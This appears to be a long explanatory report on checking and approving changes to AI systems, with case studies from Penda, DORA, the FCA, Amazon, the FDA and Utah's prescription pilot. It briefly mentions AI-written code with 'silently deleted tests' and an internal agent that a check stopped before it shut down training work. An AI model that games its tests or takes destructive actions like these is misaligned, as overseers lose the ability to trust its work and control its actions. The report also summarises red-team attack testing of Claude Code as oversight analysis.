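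| The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once | Engineers rewrote it to answer in under three seconds on average |

Staff had missed the slowness in testing and discovered it by watching clinicians at work.

In January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of its clinicians and ran it in the background for the rest, who couldn't see its alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then improved the tool's reliability, coached clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

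Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% less common among clinicians who had it, and in the following seven weeks they were 12.7% less common. Fixing the tool and coaching its users may have made it more effective, but the two changes overlapped, so the study can't separate their effects. The 8.4-point difference between the periods also has a standard error of almost 5 points, and the reduction in test-ordering errors shrank from 13.8% to 10.3%.

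The measure is rough. The published results imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* calls the baseline error rates unusually high and warns that they, and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the reductions. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat better than chance on whether it contained an error. Such random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one, so it doesn't account for the improvement. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

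Two follow-ups were less favourable. In an early audit of 100 cases, Penda's staff had found no unsafe advice from the first version. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same version and found potentially harmful advice in 7.8%. If that rate had applied to Penda's audit, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards or looked at different kinds of case. The physicians found no patient who was harmed by the advice.

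The same team's randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. An expert panel more often approved of the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A co-author said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

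Penda therefore has good evidence that its clinicians' records improved, but no clear evidence that its patients did better. A refund company can check its results more easily because it can compare each payment with what the customer was owed.

### Nadella's case for owning the tests

A company that rents its AI model can lose its improvements when the supplier replaces the model. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* describes a June 2026 essay in which Nadella says each company should build private tests of whether a model is getting better at outcomes that matter to the business. The company would also train models on records of its own work, so that each round of use improves the next. He calls this a "learning loop". In his view, a company is in control if it can switch to another model without losing the knowledge it has built up.

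In the Latent Space interview *Satya Nadella*, Nadella suggests that private tests may be a company's most valuable intellectual property. One reason is that AI developers can raise scores on public tests without making their models more useful.

The refund company's stored claims, with their correct decisions, are a private test of this kind. If its supplier retires the model, the company can run a replacement on the same claims that day. The tests may well stay useful longer than the fixes, since the Amazon researchers found that such fixes often stop working with a new model version.

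The results of training on company records are less certain. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) announced that a Microsoft model tuned to the tasks of the consultancy McKinsey had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost. A footnote describes a tenfold saving as a projection based partly on list prices. Microsoft also sells the tools for this kind of training. It hasn't published error rates over several rounds of the loop, which would show whether improvement compounds.

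A company can write a first test quickly. In *Teaching the New Loop*, a Stanford lecturer reports that all of his business students drafted one in a three-hour class. He attributes their success largely to how well they already knew their subjects. Experienced clerks should therefore help write the test for the refund desk.

### Errors that must not happen even once

The cycle starts with errors, and they usually harm someone before the company learns anything. That is unacceptable if an error sends a customer's confidential file to a stranger or bankrupts the company.

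A company can learn from errors before they harm anyone by studying near misses and failures in a test environment. For example, Anthropic's check stopped an internal agent that was about to shut down hundreds of processors' worth of training work, and its staff could investigate the incident as if the damage had happened. But a company shouldn't wait for evidence before guarding against the worst actions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright. Gusto, a business software company, gives its agents narrow permissions, and one of its engineers still approves each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their examples show what is possible but not how well these precautions work.

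The objection is right that error rates don't justify allowing such an action, but it isn't an argument for human review, because reviewers also let errors through.

### Attackers look for what is left

Fraudsters adapt to fixes, so stopping them is harder than deleting an old policy page. If the company blocks one kind of forged receipt, fraudsters will try another, so a low fraud rate last month is weak evidence of a low rate next month.

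In Anthropic's results, for example, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 simulated attacks ten times each against Claude Code with the automated check switched on, and none succeeded. But repeating the same attack adds little evidence, so by the 3/n rule the 72 attacks only rule out a success rate above about 4% for attacks of that kind. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, while a determined attacker would study the current one.

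The company can keep a separate record of fraud, pay outsiders to look for new weaknesses and hold some of their attacks back for the retest, as Apollo did. It should also limit how much a fraudster can gain from a successful attack, for example by capping each customer's refunds until a person has checked the account. Fraudsters can also learn what human reviewers look for and adapt to it. These measures reduce the losses but don't eliminate them, so the company should budget for fraud testing every month.

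### Scores can rise while the work stays the same

If a manager rewards staff for fewer wrong payments, the staff can get there by making the agent refuse more claims. They can also easily adjust the agent until it passes a stored test of 200 old claims, but its score on that test then doesn't measure how often it gets new claims wrong.

Penda's improved figures could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Clinicians knew that managers tracked their unresolved red alerts, and they could clear an alert by writing fuller notes. The physicians who rated the visits also worked from those notes. The figures alone can't separate the two explanations, and the trial that followed patients found no significant benefit.

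A company can make gaming harder by reporting wrong payments and wrong refusals separately and by estimating the error rate only from new, randomly chosen claims. Someone who doesn't benefit from a good score should choose and judge the sample. The company should also check now and then that customers received what they were owed. Human review can be gamed too, since a reviewer with an approval target can meet it without reading anything.

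### A fix can break something else

Anthropic's stronger check caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Starting from 120 misses in 1,000 attacks, that means about 60 fewer misses and 18 new ones, which still cuts the total to about 78.

The same side effect would make the refund agent worse. It already gets 9,800 of 10,000 claims right, so a fix that corrected 130 of its 200 errors but broke 2% of the correct decisions would add 196 new errors, for a total of 266. Even breaking 10 correct decisions, about 1 in 1,000, would erase the advantage of having 70 errors instead of 80. The better a system already is, the more a company needs to test whether its fixes break cases that work.

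Regression tests and shadow mode catch much of this damage, and a gradual release limits the rest. Making one change at a time lets staff tell which change to reverse. If a fix affects too much, the company may do better to leave the agent unchanged and send that type of claim to a person.

### The people who correct errors make mistakes too

Process improvement relies on people to say what the right answer was. In the Penda trial, the expert panel rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but found clinicians' decisions on whether to follow them unjustified in 72% of cases. With the first version, clinicians had at least partly followed 67 of the 115 pieces of harmful advice. A company that trained its AI on what these clinicians accepted and rejected would have taught it many of their mistakes.

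Where possible, staff should determine the right answer from facts, such as the receipt and the order record, rather than from a reviewer's decision. When the answer requires judgment, two people should decide separately, and a third should resolve any disagreement.

Finding causes also requires less accuracy than correcting individual claims. Suppose staff assign the wrong cause to a fifth of their 50 sampled errors, at random. Outdated policy text would still rank above wrong customer records about nine times in ten, and the company would fix the same thing. Retraining is more sensitive to wrong labels because the model may learn from each one. Mistakes in the same direction, such as those caused by reviewers' reluctance to overturn refusals, also don't cancel out, however many claims the company collects.

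## Approve changes to the AI system

A company may change its refund agent every week to improve it. Staff replace a policy page, reword an instruction or switch to a new model, and any of these changes can make the agent mishandle claims it used to get right. Someone therefore has to decide which changes go live.

Software companies mostly approve changes in one of two ways. Some use a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that meets every week or two to approve or reject proposed changes. Others rely on peer review, in which a colleague of the author reads the change and automated tests check it. Companies that use peer review often release the change to a few users first.

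### What a board costs and what it protects

Waiting for a board's approval delays good changes. Suppose staff have a fix for the outdated policy text that causes 90 wrong decisions and $8,500 in losses a month. If the board meets every two weeks, the fix waits a week on average, which leads to about 21 more wrong decisions and $2,000 more in losses.

Waiting also encourages teams to bundle changes. If each change has a 5% chance of breaking something, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one bad change. Releasing the ten separately would produce just as many bad changes, but staff would know at once which one to reverse. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that studies how companies deliver software, argues that slow approval makes failures more likely in this way. Companies respond by adding more approvals, which makes the batches even larger.

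But people outside the team may know things the team does not, for example that the legal department is about to rewrite the returns policy. Forrester's *The New Change Management* lists coordination, lower risk and a record for auditors as the legitimate purposes of a change process.

Many regulated companies must also ensure separation of duties, which means that no single person controls a process from start to finish. Without it, an engineer could raise the refund limit, approve the change and send refunds to friends. A board meets this requirement, but so does peer review, because the approver only has to be someone other than the author.

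AI tools make it easy to break this rule by accident. An engineer who asks a programming agent for a change and then approves the result has controlled both the writing and the approval. The company should treat that engineer as the author and require a second person's approval. Authors also shouldn't be able to alter the tests that their own changes must pass. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the software researcher Gene Kim mentions "silently deleted tests" among the problems he has seen with AI-written code.

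### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from surveys that DORA's founders ran from 2014 to 2017, which drew more than 23,000 responses from people at over 2,000 organisations. Respondents reported how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures and what share of their changes failed. They also reported whether their organisation approved changes through an outside body, through peer review or not at all.

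*Accelerate*, the 2018 book by DORA's founders, found that outside approval of changes correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". DORA's 2019 survey also found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failures.

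These results do not prove that a company could abolish its board without having more failures. Each survey measured approvals and failures at the same time, so it can't show which came first, and companies often introduce boards because their changes keep failing. Boards are probably also more common where changes are riskier. Suppose a board cuts a bank's failure rate from 8% to 4%, and a start-up without a board also has a failure rate of 4%. A survey comparing the two would show no correlation between boards and failures.

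The share of failed changes was also hard to measure. According to RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, it fitted poorly with DORA's other measures, so in 2024 DORA added a second measure of instability, the share of releases that teams had to make unexpectedly because of a problem in live use. Random errors in a measure tend to hide real correlations, so the finding that boards don't reduce failures is weaker than the finding that they slow changes down.

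A large company could test whether an approval board prevents more failures than peer review by randomly assigning half of its medium-risk changes to each. It would need more than 1,000 changes in each half to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 4% with peer review to 2% with the board.

### A million changes at British financial firms

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), studied companies' own records of changes and failures in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). The report covers over a million changes from 2019 and is based mainly on data from 23 firms. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA suggests that many boards act more as "flight control", coordinating changes instead of checking them.

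A high approval rate may only mean that most proposals are good, as with the approvals of Claude Code's users. A board may also help before it meets, because teams that expect questions may prepare better or drop a weak proposal. But it is hard to defend a board that rejects nothing. The firms averaged about 3,000 major changes each, and just over 110 of these led to incidents. If a board at an average firm had reviewed every major change and rejected none, it would have approved all the changes that led to incidents.

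| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Major changes failed more than twice as often as changes in general, even though they usually got more scrutiny. They are also more complex and harder to split up, so their higher failure rate doesn't show that scrutiny is useless. Emergency changes, which skip or speed up some of the usual checks, failed slightly less often than average. The FCA suggests that people may be more careful in an emergency, or that they may record a new failure under the incident they were already fixing.

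Johnston, whose company Kosli sells software that automates approvals, calls boards "risk theatre", but the FCA's findings are more mixed. Firms had fewer incidents per change if their governance arrangements had lasted more than a year, or if they made smaller, more frequent releases. Firms that did more of their work using DevOps, a method that joins development and operations and usually automates releases, had a slightly higher failure rate, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. The FCA also warns that peer review and manual testing are prone to human error, so a company that replaces its board with one colleague's approval still needs good automated tests.

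Forrester found that effective change management correlated with better availability, meaning systems were out of service less often. This correlation was among the strongest in its research. But sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or the failure rate. Forrester also points out that the *Accelerate* research compared central approval with local approval and did not test whether companies need a change process.

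Forrester's evidence has the same weakness as DORA's, and people whose systems rarely fail are likely to describe their change process as effective. Still, none of these sources supports treating every change the same way. DORA recommends detecting high-risk changes early and scrutinizing them more, which leaves room for outside reviewers who understand the risk.

### More changes to approve

AI increases the number of changes that need approval. DORA's 2024 survey linked AI use to slower and less stable delivery, with an estimated 7.2% fall in stability for every 25% rise in AI adoption. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals linked AI use to faster delivery, but still to more instability. According to TechTarget, DORA measured the effects differently in the two years, so the figures don't show whether the instability linked to AI use decreased.

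DORA measures instability as a share of releases, so making more changes doesn't automatically raise it. If that share rises, failures grow faster than changes. For example, if a team goes from 100 changes a month to 200 and its failure rate rises from 4% to 5%, its monthly failures rise from 4 to 10.

Data from 2026 are mixed. According to DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, failure rates at many organisations swing by as much as three percentage points around a typical 4%, and engineers have become less confident in their changes. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports data from the testing company CircleCI on more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. The success rate for the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams weren't delivering faster because reviewing and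 combining changes had not become much easier.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the extra checking a "verification tax" and advises companies to expand testing and change approval as the volume of code grows. A board can't easily expand its approvals. If it has two hours to review 20 changes, it can spend six minutes on each, but only three if the number of changes doubles. Automated tests can run on every change. Spotify's merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to reverse changes.

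### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon added human approvals after a series of failures. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. NDTV gives figures for the lost orders from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. On 5 March, it lost another 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

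The Financial Times then reported on a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's version of the report, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), quotes the phrases "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" from the note. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, had reportedly written that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026).

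Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the meeting document, reported that someone had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

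The internal documents also describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems that directly affect customers. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* lists stricter reviews, more documentation and automated reliability checks. According to NDTV, two people had to review each change. Treadwell called the measures temporary and promised "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning checks by fixed rules and by AI agents.

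The reset is consistent with Amazon's denial, because the reported rules cover changes to critical systems whether or not an engineer used AI. Limiting the rules to 335 systems avoids the mistake of treating every change alike.

It is less clear that a second reviewer would have prevented the outages. The change of 5 March had skipped the existing approval process, and Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorisation among the causes of the wider trend. A new approval rule prevents this only if the software blocks unapproved changes. In the wiki incident, a second engineer might have consulted the same outdated page. The lasting fix is to correct or remove the page, as it was for the refund agent's old policy text. Amazon also said its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have. Releasing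 changes gradually limits such damage even if nobody spots the error beforehand. Amazon later argued against relying on human approval.

Fewer outages in the following months would not prove that the reset worked, because four severe incidents in a week is extreme and quieter weeks would probably have followed anyway. A fairer test would compare the rate of failures per change in the 335 systems over many months with the rate in similar systems outside the reset.

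### Approve a range of changes in advance

Regulators of medical AI face a similar problem. If they must approve every improvement, patients may wait months for a better version. If companies can change a system without approval, the version in use may soon differ from the one the regulators approved.

In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA a way to approve a range of future changes in advance. A device's maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application for each. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts:

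- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls those risks

Suppose a company sells software that finds suspicious spots on lung scans, and it wants to extend the software to images from new brands of scanner. In its plan, the company might commit to testing each new version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to releasing it only if it finds at least 90% of the spots without raising more false alarms than before. The company could not use the plan to add heart disease detection, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

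The FDA reviews how a company will make and test changes instead of reviewing every resulting version. This approach only works for changes the company can foresee, and it also depends heavily on the tests being hard to pass by luck.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A provider must assess whether its system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation are not substantial.

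Once the high-risk duties start, this rule would apply to the credit agent but not to the refund agent. If the provider has documented how it will retrain the agent on new repayment data and what accuracy each version must reach, it can retrain within those limits without a new assessment. A lender that substantially modifies a credit agent it bought becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

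The EU's rule provides less outside control than the FDA's. The FDA reads a plan before the maker can use it, whereas under the EU's rule the provider of a credit agent does its own assessment. A provider could write a vague plan that seems to cover almost any change, and it might go unread outside the company until something went wrong.

### A change plan for the refund agent

The refund company can use the same idea without a regulator. A board with members from finance, customer service and legal approves one plan, and the refund team then makes changes within it. DORA recommends a similar role for boards, in which they coordinate teams, improve the process and decide on trade-offs between speed and risk.

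| Change | Who approves it | What it must pass | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace an outdated policy page with the current text | One colleague, who compares it with the official policy | Regression tests | All claims, the same day |
| Reword instructions or change the refund calculation | One colleague | Regression tests and a week in shadow mode | A tenth of claims for two weeks, then all |
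| Switch to a new model version | One colleague and the head of refunds | The same tests, plus simulated fraud | A tenth of claims for four weeks, then all |
| Raise the refund limit, accept new kinds of claim, open more customer data to the agent, or weaken a test or review | The board | Tests that the board chooses | As the board decides |
| Return to the previous version | Anyone on duty | No new tests | At once, with a report to the board the next working day |

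The release software enforces these rules, so nobody can skip them by accident. In every row except the last, the approver must be someone other than the author. The board decides on changes to the plan itself, because otherwise the team could lower a threshold whenever a change it favoured failed to meet it.

A new version must correct more decisions than it breaks to pass its week in shadow mode. The harmful fix in the earlier example corrected 130 errors a month but broke 196 correct decisions, or about 33 corrections and 49 new errors in a typical week. It would still pass by luck in about 3% of weeks. If the team tried 20 equally harmful versions, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one would pass. The plan should therefore limit how many times the team can retry a failed change before the board reviews it.

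A version that passes then decides a tenth of the claims, or 250 a week. Judges check all of them, and the company goes back to the old version if they find five or more errors. This is the test used in a normal week of sampling, so a version with a 4% error rate will almost certainly fail it. It would make about 10 errors in its first week, instead of about 100 if it decided every claim. A version with a 2% error rate has an 81% chance of failing at least once in two weeks. People still review every large claim, whichever version handled it.

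Switching back to the old version doesn't recover money already sent. Judges must therefore recheck the claims the faulty version decided, and the company must pay customers whose claims were wrongly refused. The team should also practise switching back every few months, because an old version may no longer work with a newer customer database. Firms at the FCA's workshops stressed well-tested plans for reversing changes as a way to limit the effect on customers.

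The plan also has to cover changes that suppliers make. The FCA found that most firms did not track these changes, although changes caused 22% of the incidents at suppliers that firms reported in 2019. A model supplier might update its model overnight and change how the refund agent behaves without the company's approval. The company should use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also run its regression tests every night. If 10 of 200 stored claims fail when the team has changed nothing, staff should suspect the supplier and return the affected claims to human review until they know the cause.

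Every three months, the board should look at how many changes the team reversed, how long changes waited and how much harm the bad ones did. If new instructions regularly pass shadow mode and then fail on live claims, the test is too weak and the board should require a longer one. If the board has approved every request to raise the refund limit, it should check how losses changed after each increase before it approves another.

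## Show a regulator that a controlled process can replace inspection

A company that wants people to review fewer AI decisions may need a regulator's consent as well as its board's. Drug makers and slaughterhouses have sought similar permission for decades, and an AI prescription service and the operators of driverless cars have done so more recently. Regulators set different conditions, and some required too little.

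### Why testing finished infusions was not enough

Intravenous fluids go straight into a patient's bloodstream, so a contaminated bottle can kill. In 1970 and 1971, bottles from Abbott Laboratories infected 378 patients in 25 US hospitals. Bacteria were living in the lining of a new type of screw cap and got into the fluid when staff opened the bottle, so a test of the fluid in sealed bottles could easily miss them. In 1972, patients in Plymouth, England, died after receiving infusions from a steriliser load in which trapped air had kept the lower bottles too cool. A sample from the top of the load could have passed a test.

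Small samples would be weak evidence even if contamination were spread evenly. Suppose 1% of a batch is contaminated and the manufacturer tests 20 units. The chance of finding at least one bad unit is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

The batch passes the other 82% of the time. A 95% chance of detection requires testing about 300 units, and the manufacturer can't test the whole batch because the test destroys each unit.

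Before 1963, the FDA could prove that a manufacturing process had failed only by analysing samples of the finished product, as Bernard Loftus, a former FDA director, recounts in *Literature review pharmaceutical process validation*. The agency's 1978 rules required drug makers to validate any sterilisation process. Validation means producing documented evidence that a process reliably does what it should. In 1987 the FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* set out validation principles for drugs and medical devices generally.

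A binding rule for devices followed in 1996. It required manufacturers to validate any process whose results later inspection and testing could not fully verify. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's device rule has instead incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires validation where a manufacturer cannot verify the output or does not verify it. A manufacturer that could inspect every item but stops doing so therefore has to validate the process too.

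### How a manufacturer proves a one-in-a-million risk

Regulators generally expect no more than a one-in-a-million chance that a heat-sterilised item still contains a living microbe. By the 3/n rule, to show this by testing alone, manufacturers would have to test three million items and find them all clean. They instead measure how fast heat kills very resistant spores in the coolest part of the load.

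Suppose each minute at 121°C kills 90% of the spores. A package that starts with a million spores has an average of one left after six minutes. After twelve minutes, about one package in a million still has a live spore. Real products carry fewer and less heat-resistant microbes, which adds a margin of safety. Since the 1980s, the FDA has allowed some manufacturers with this kind of evidence to release products on the temperature and pressure records alone, without a sterility test.

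Some drugs can't survive the heat of sterilization, so workers have to fill sterile containers under sterile conditions. No formula predicts how often a worker will contaminate one. Manufacturers therefore fill thousands of containers with nutrient broth instead of the drug and see whether anything grows. Even 5,000 clean containers only rule out a contamination rate above 0.06%, which is far higher than one in a million. The FDA expects manufacturers to repeat this test about twice a year on each line, with each shift's usual staff.

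Approval doesn't end the manufacturer's duties in either case. Fierce Pharma's *Statistics star in validation guidance update* lists the three stages in the FDA's 2011 guidance as process design, process qualification and continued process verification. In the third stage, the manufacturer keeps collecting data to show that the process is still under control. After a significant change to the equipment or the product, the manufacturer may have to validate the process again.

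### Meat inspectors and the carcasses they had to see

US law requires federal inspectors to examine the carcasses of livestock and poultry after slaughter. For most of the 20th century, inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which can reveal a tumour but not *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. In 1993, hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made about 700 people ill with *E. coli*, and four children died.

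In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required every plant to write a hazard control plan. The plant had to identify the points where contamination could get in or grow, set a measurable limit for each, such as a temperature, and record what it did when a measurement broke the limit. The department also ran its own *Salmonella* tests. Its national surveys had found the bacteria on 20% of chickens, so it set 20% as the standard. A chicken plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 samples were positive. A plant with *Salmonella* on exactly 20% of its chickens would pass about 80% of the time, and one at 30% would pass about 20% of the time.

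The USDA then tried to change the inspectors' job in a trial at some plants. Company employees would sort the carcasses and remove bad ones, while federal inspectors watched them and checked samples. The inspectors' union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued. The USDA argued that overseeing the employees counted as inspection. In *AFGE v. Glickman* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled for the union, saying the inspectors would be "inspecting people not carcasses".

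The USDA responded by putting a federal inspector at a fixed point on each line to look at each carcass after employees had sorted it. The union sued again, but in *AFGE v. Veneman* (2002) the same court accepted the revised trial. A 2014 rule offered a similar arrangement to chicken plants across the country, with lines running at up to 140 birds a minute, which gives one inspector 0.43 seconds per bird at top speed.

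Both rulings were based on the statute's requirement that an official inspect carcasses, not on which method finds more contamination. Half a second of an official's attention met that requirement. A court may take an equally literal view of any other rule that requires a person to verify each case.

### What happened to *Salmonella*

The share of chickens that tested positive in the USDA's programme fell to about 9% in 2000, less than half the earlier baseline, then rose to 16% by 2005. In 2006 the department began testing the worst plants more often and moved towards publishing their results, and the share fell to about 7% by 2008. The department chose which plants to test for enforcement purposes, not at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to the national rate. They suggest that hazard plans worked better when someone outside the plant kept testing.

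A court had meanwhile weakened the department's main sanction. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, failed the *Salmonella* tests three times, and the USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 another federal appeals court ruled that the USDA could not do this. The bacteria might have come in with the meat the company bought, so a failed test didn't prove the plant was insanitary. A regulator that accepts an error rate in place of inspection therefore needs clear legal power to act when a company exceeds that rate, even if the company blames its suppliers.

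As with the Penda clinics' tool, the measurements closest to the process improved, but the benefit to people's health is unclear. The rate of *Salmonella* infections in the US has changed little since the late 1990s, although many infections come from eggs, vegetables and other foods. The evidence on replacing inspectors with company sorters is even weaker. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the USDA's evaluation of its hog-plant trial, which covered only five plants.

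### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah became a test site for the same idea in medical AI. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI service that renews existing prescriptions for $4 each. It covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. State law reserves prescribing decisions for licensed professionals, but a state office can temporarily waive rules to test AI.

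The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state has since changed the first step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

| Phase | Cases covered | What doctors check |
| --- | --- | --- |
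| 1 | Originally the first 250 patients; now the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The change is an improvement, because 250 good renewals of blood pressure pills are little evidence that renewals of antidepressants will be good too. The state must also approve each move from the first phase to the second.

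Doctors objected to the pilot soon after it started. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for its suspension. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* that doctors still reviewed every renewal and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

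### What Utah's numbers can support

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor did not approve one, a second doctor reviewed it. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

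The second figure is biased upward because a second doctor examined only the disagreements, a step that could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fair check would also have sampled the renewals that the first doctor approved.

Whether the AI passes could depend on which figure counts. For newer pilots, in which an AI also diagnoses and treats a few conditions, Utah requires at least 95% agreement with doctors. Under that rule, Doctronic would fail at 91% and pass at 97%. Doctronic's own agreement with the state uses the rate of agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark.

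Agreement between the AI and the doctors also can't reveal errors caused by missing information, because the doctors judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that public materials don't show that the AI can see laboratory results. If a patient wrongly says that a recent thyroid test was normal, the AI and the doctor may both approve the wrong dose.

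Nonalgorithmic summarises later data, covering January to September, that journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, the disagreement rate was above 2%. This rate counts disagreements rather than injuries, and the company reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

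The volume is too low for the planned checks to show much. By the 3/n rule, finding no unsafe renewals among 250 rules out only an unsafe rate above 1.2%. The third phase provides even less evidence. If the AI completes 67 renewals a month, the most that the nine-month total allows, a 10% sample contains about seven. If 2% of renewals were unsafe, a sample of seven would have only a 13% chance of including one. The agreement should set a minimum number of cases to check as well as a percentage.

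Utah could easily close two more gaps. Nobody has published how often the state's doctors renew a prescription that they should have changed or stopped, so there is no human error rate to compare with the AI's. The state could mix a few hundred of doctors' ordinary renewals with the AI's and have clinicians judge them without knowing which are which. It could also test the company's reviewing doctors with planted errors, since a doctor who approves everything will agree perfectly with the AI.

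Under Utah's rules for the newer pilots, a severe adverse event immediately returns the system to full review by doctors, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. The Doctronic agreement has no such automatic return, although either side can end the agreement at any time.

### Driverless cars got permission before they had proof

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. In August 2023 it let Waymo and Cruise charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. By then, Waymo's cars had driven only a few million miles without anyone at the wheel, far too few to draw conclusions about deaths.

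About 1.2 Americans die in traffic per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to rule out a rate that high. A fleet twice as safe as average would have only a 22% chance of doing so. It would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it was better than average.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to detect a difference in their rate. Waymo's researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same cities. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent, with a plausible range from 39% to 99%. After 96 million miles, up to June 2025, the reduction was 91% for these crashes and 80% for crashes with any injury.

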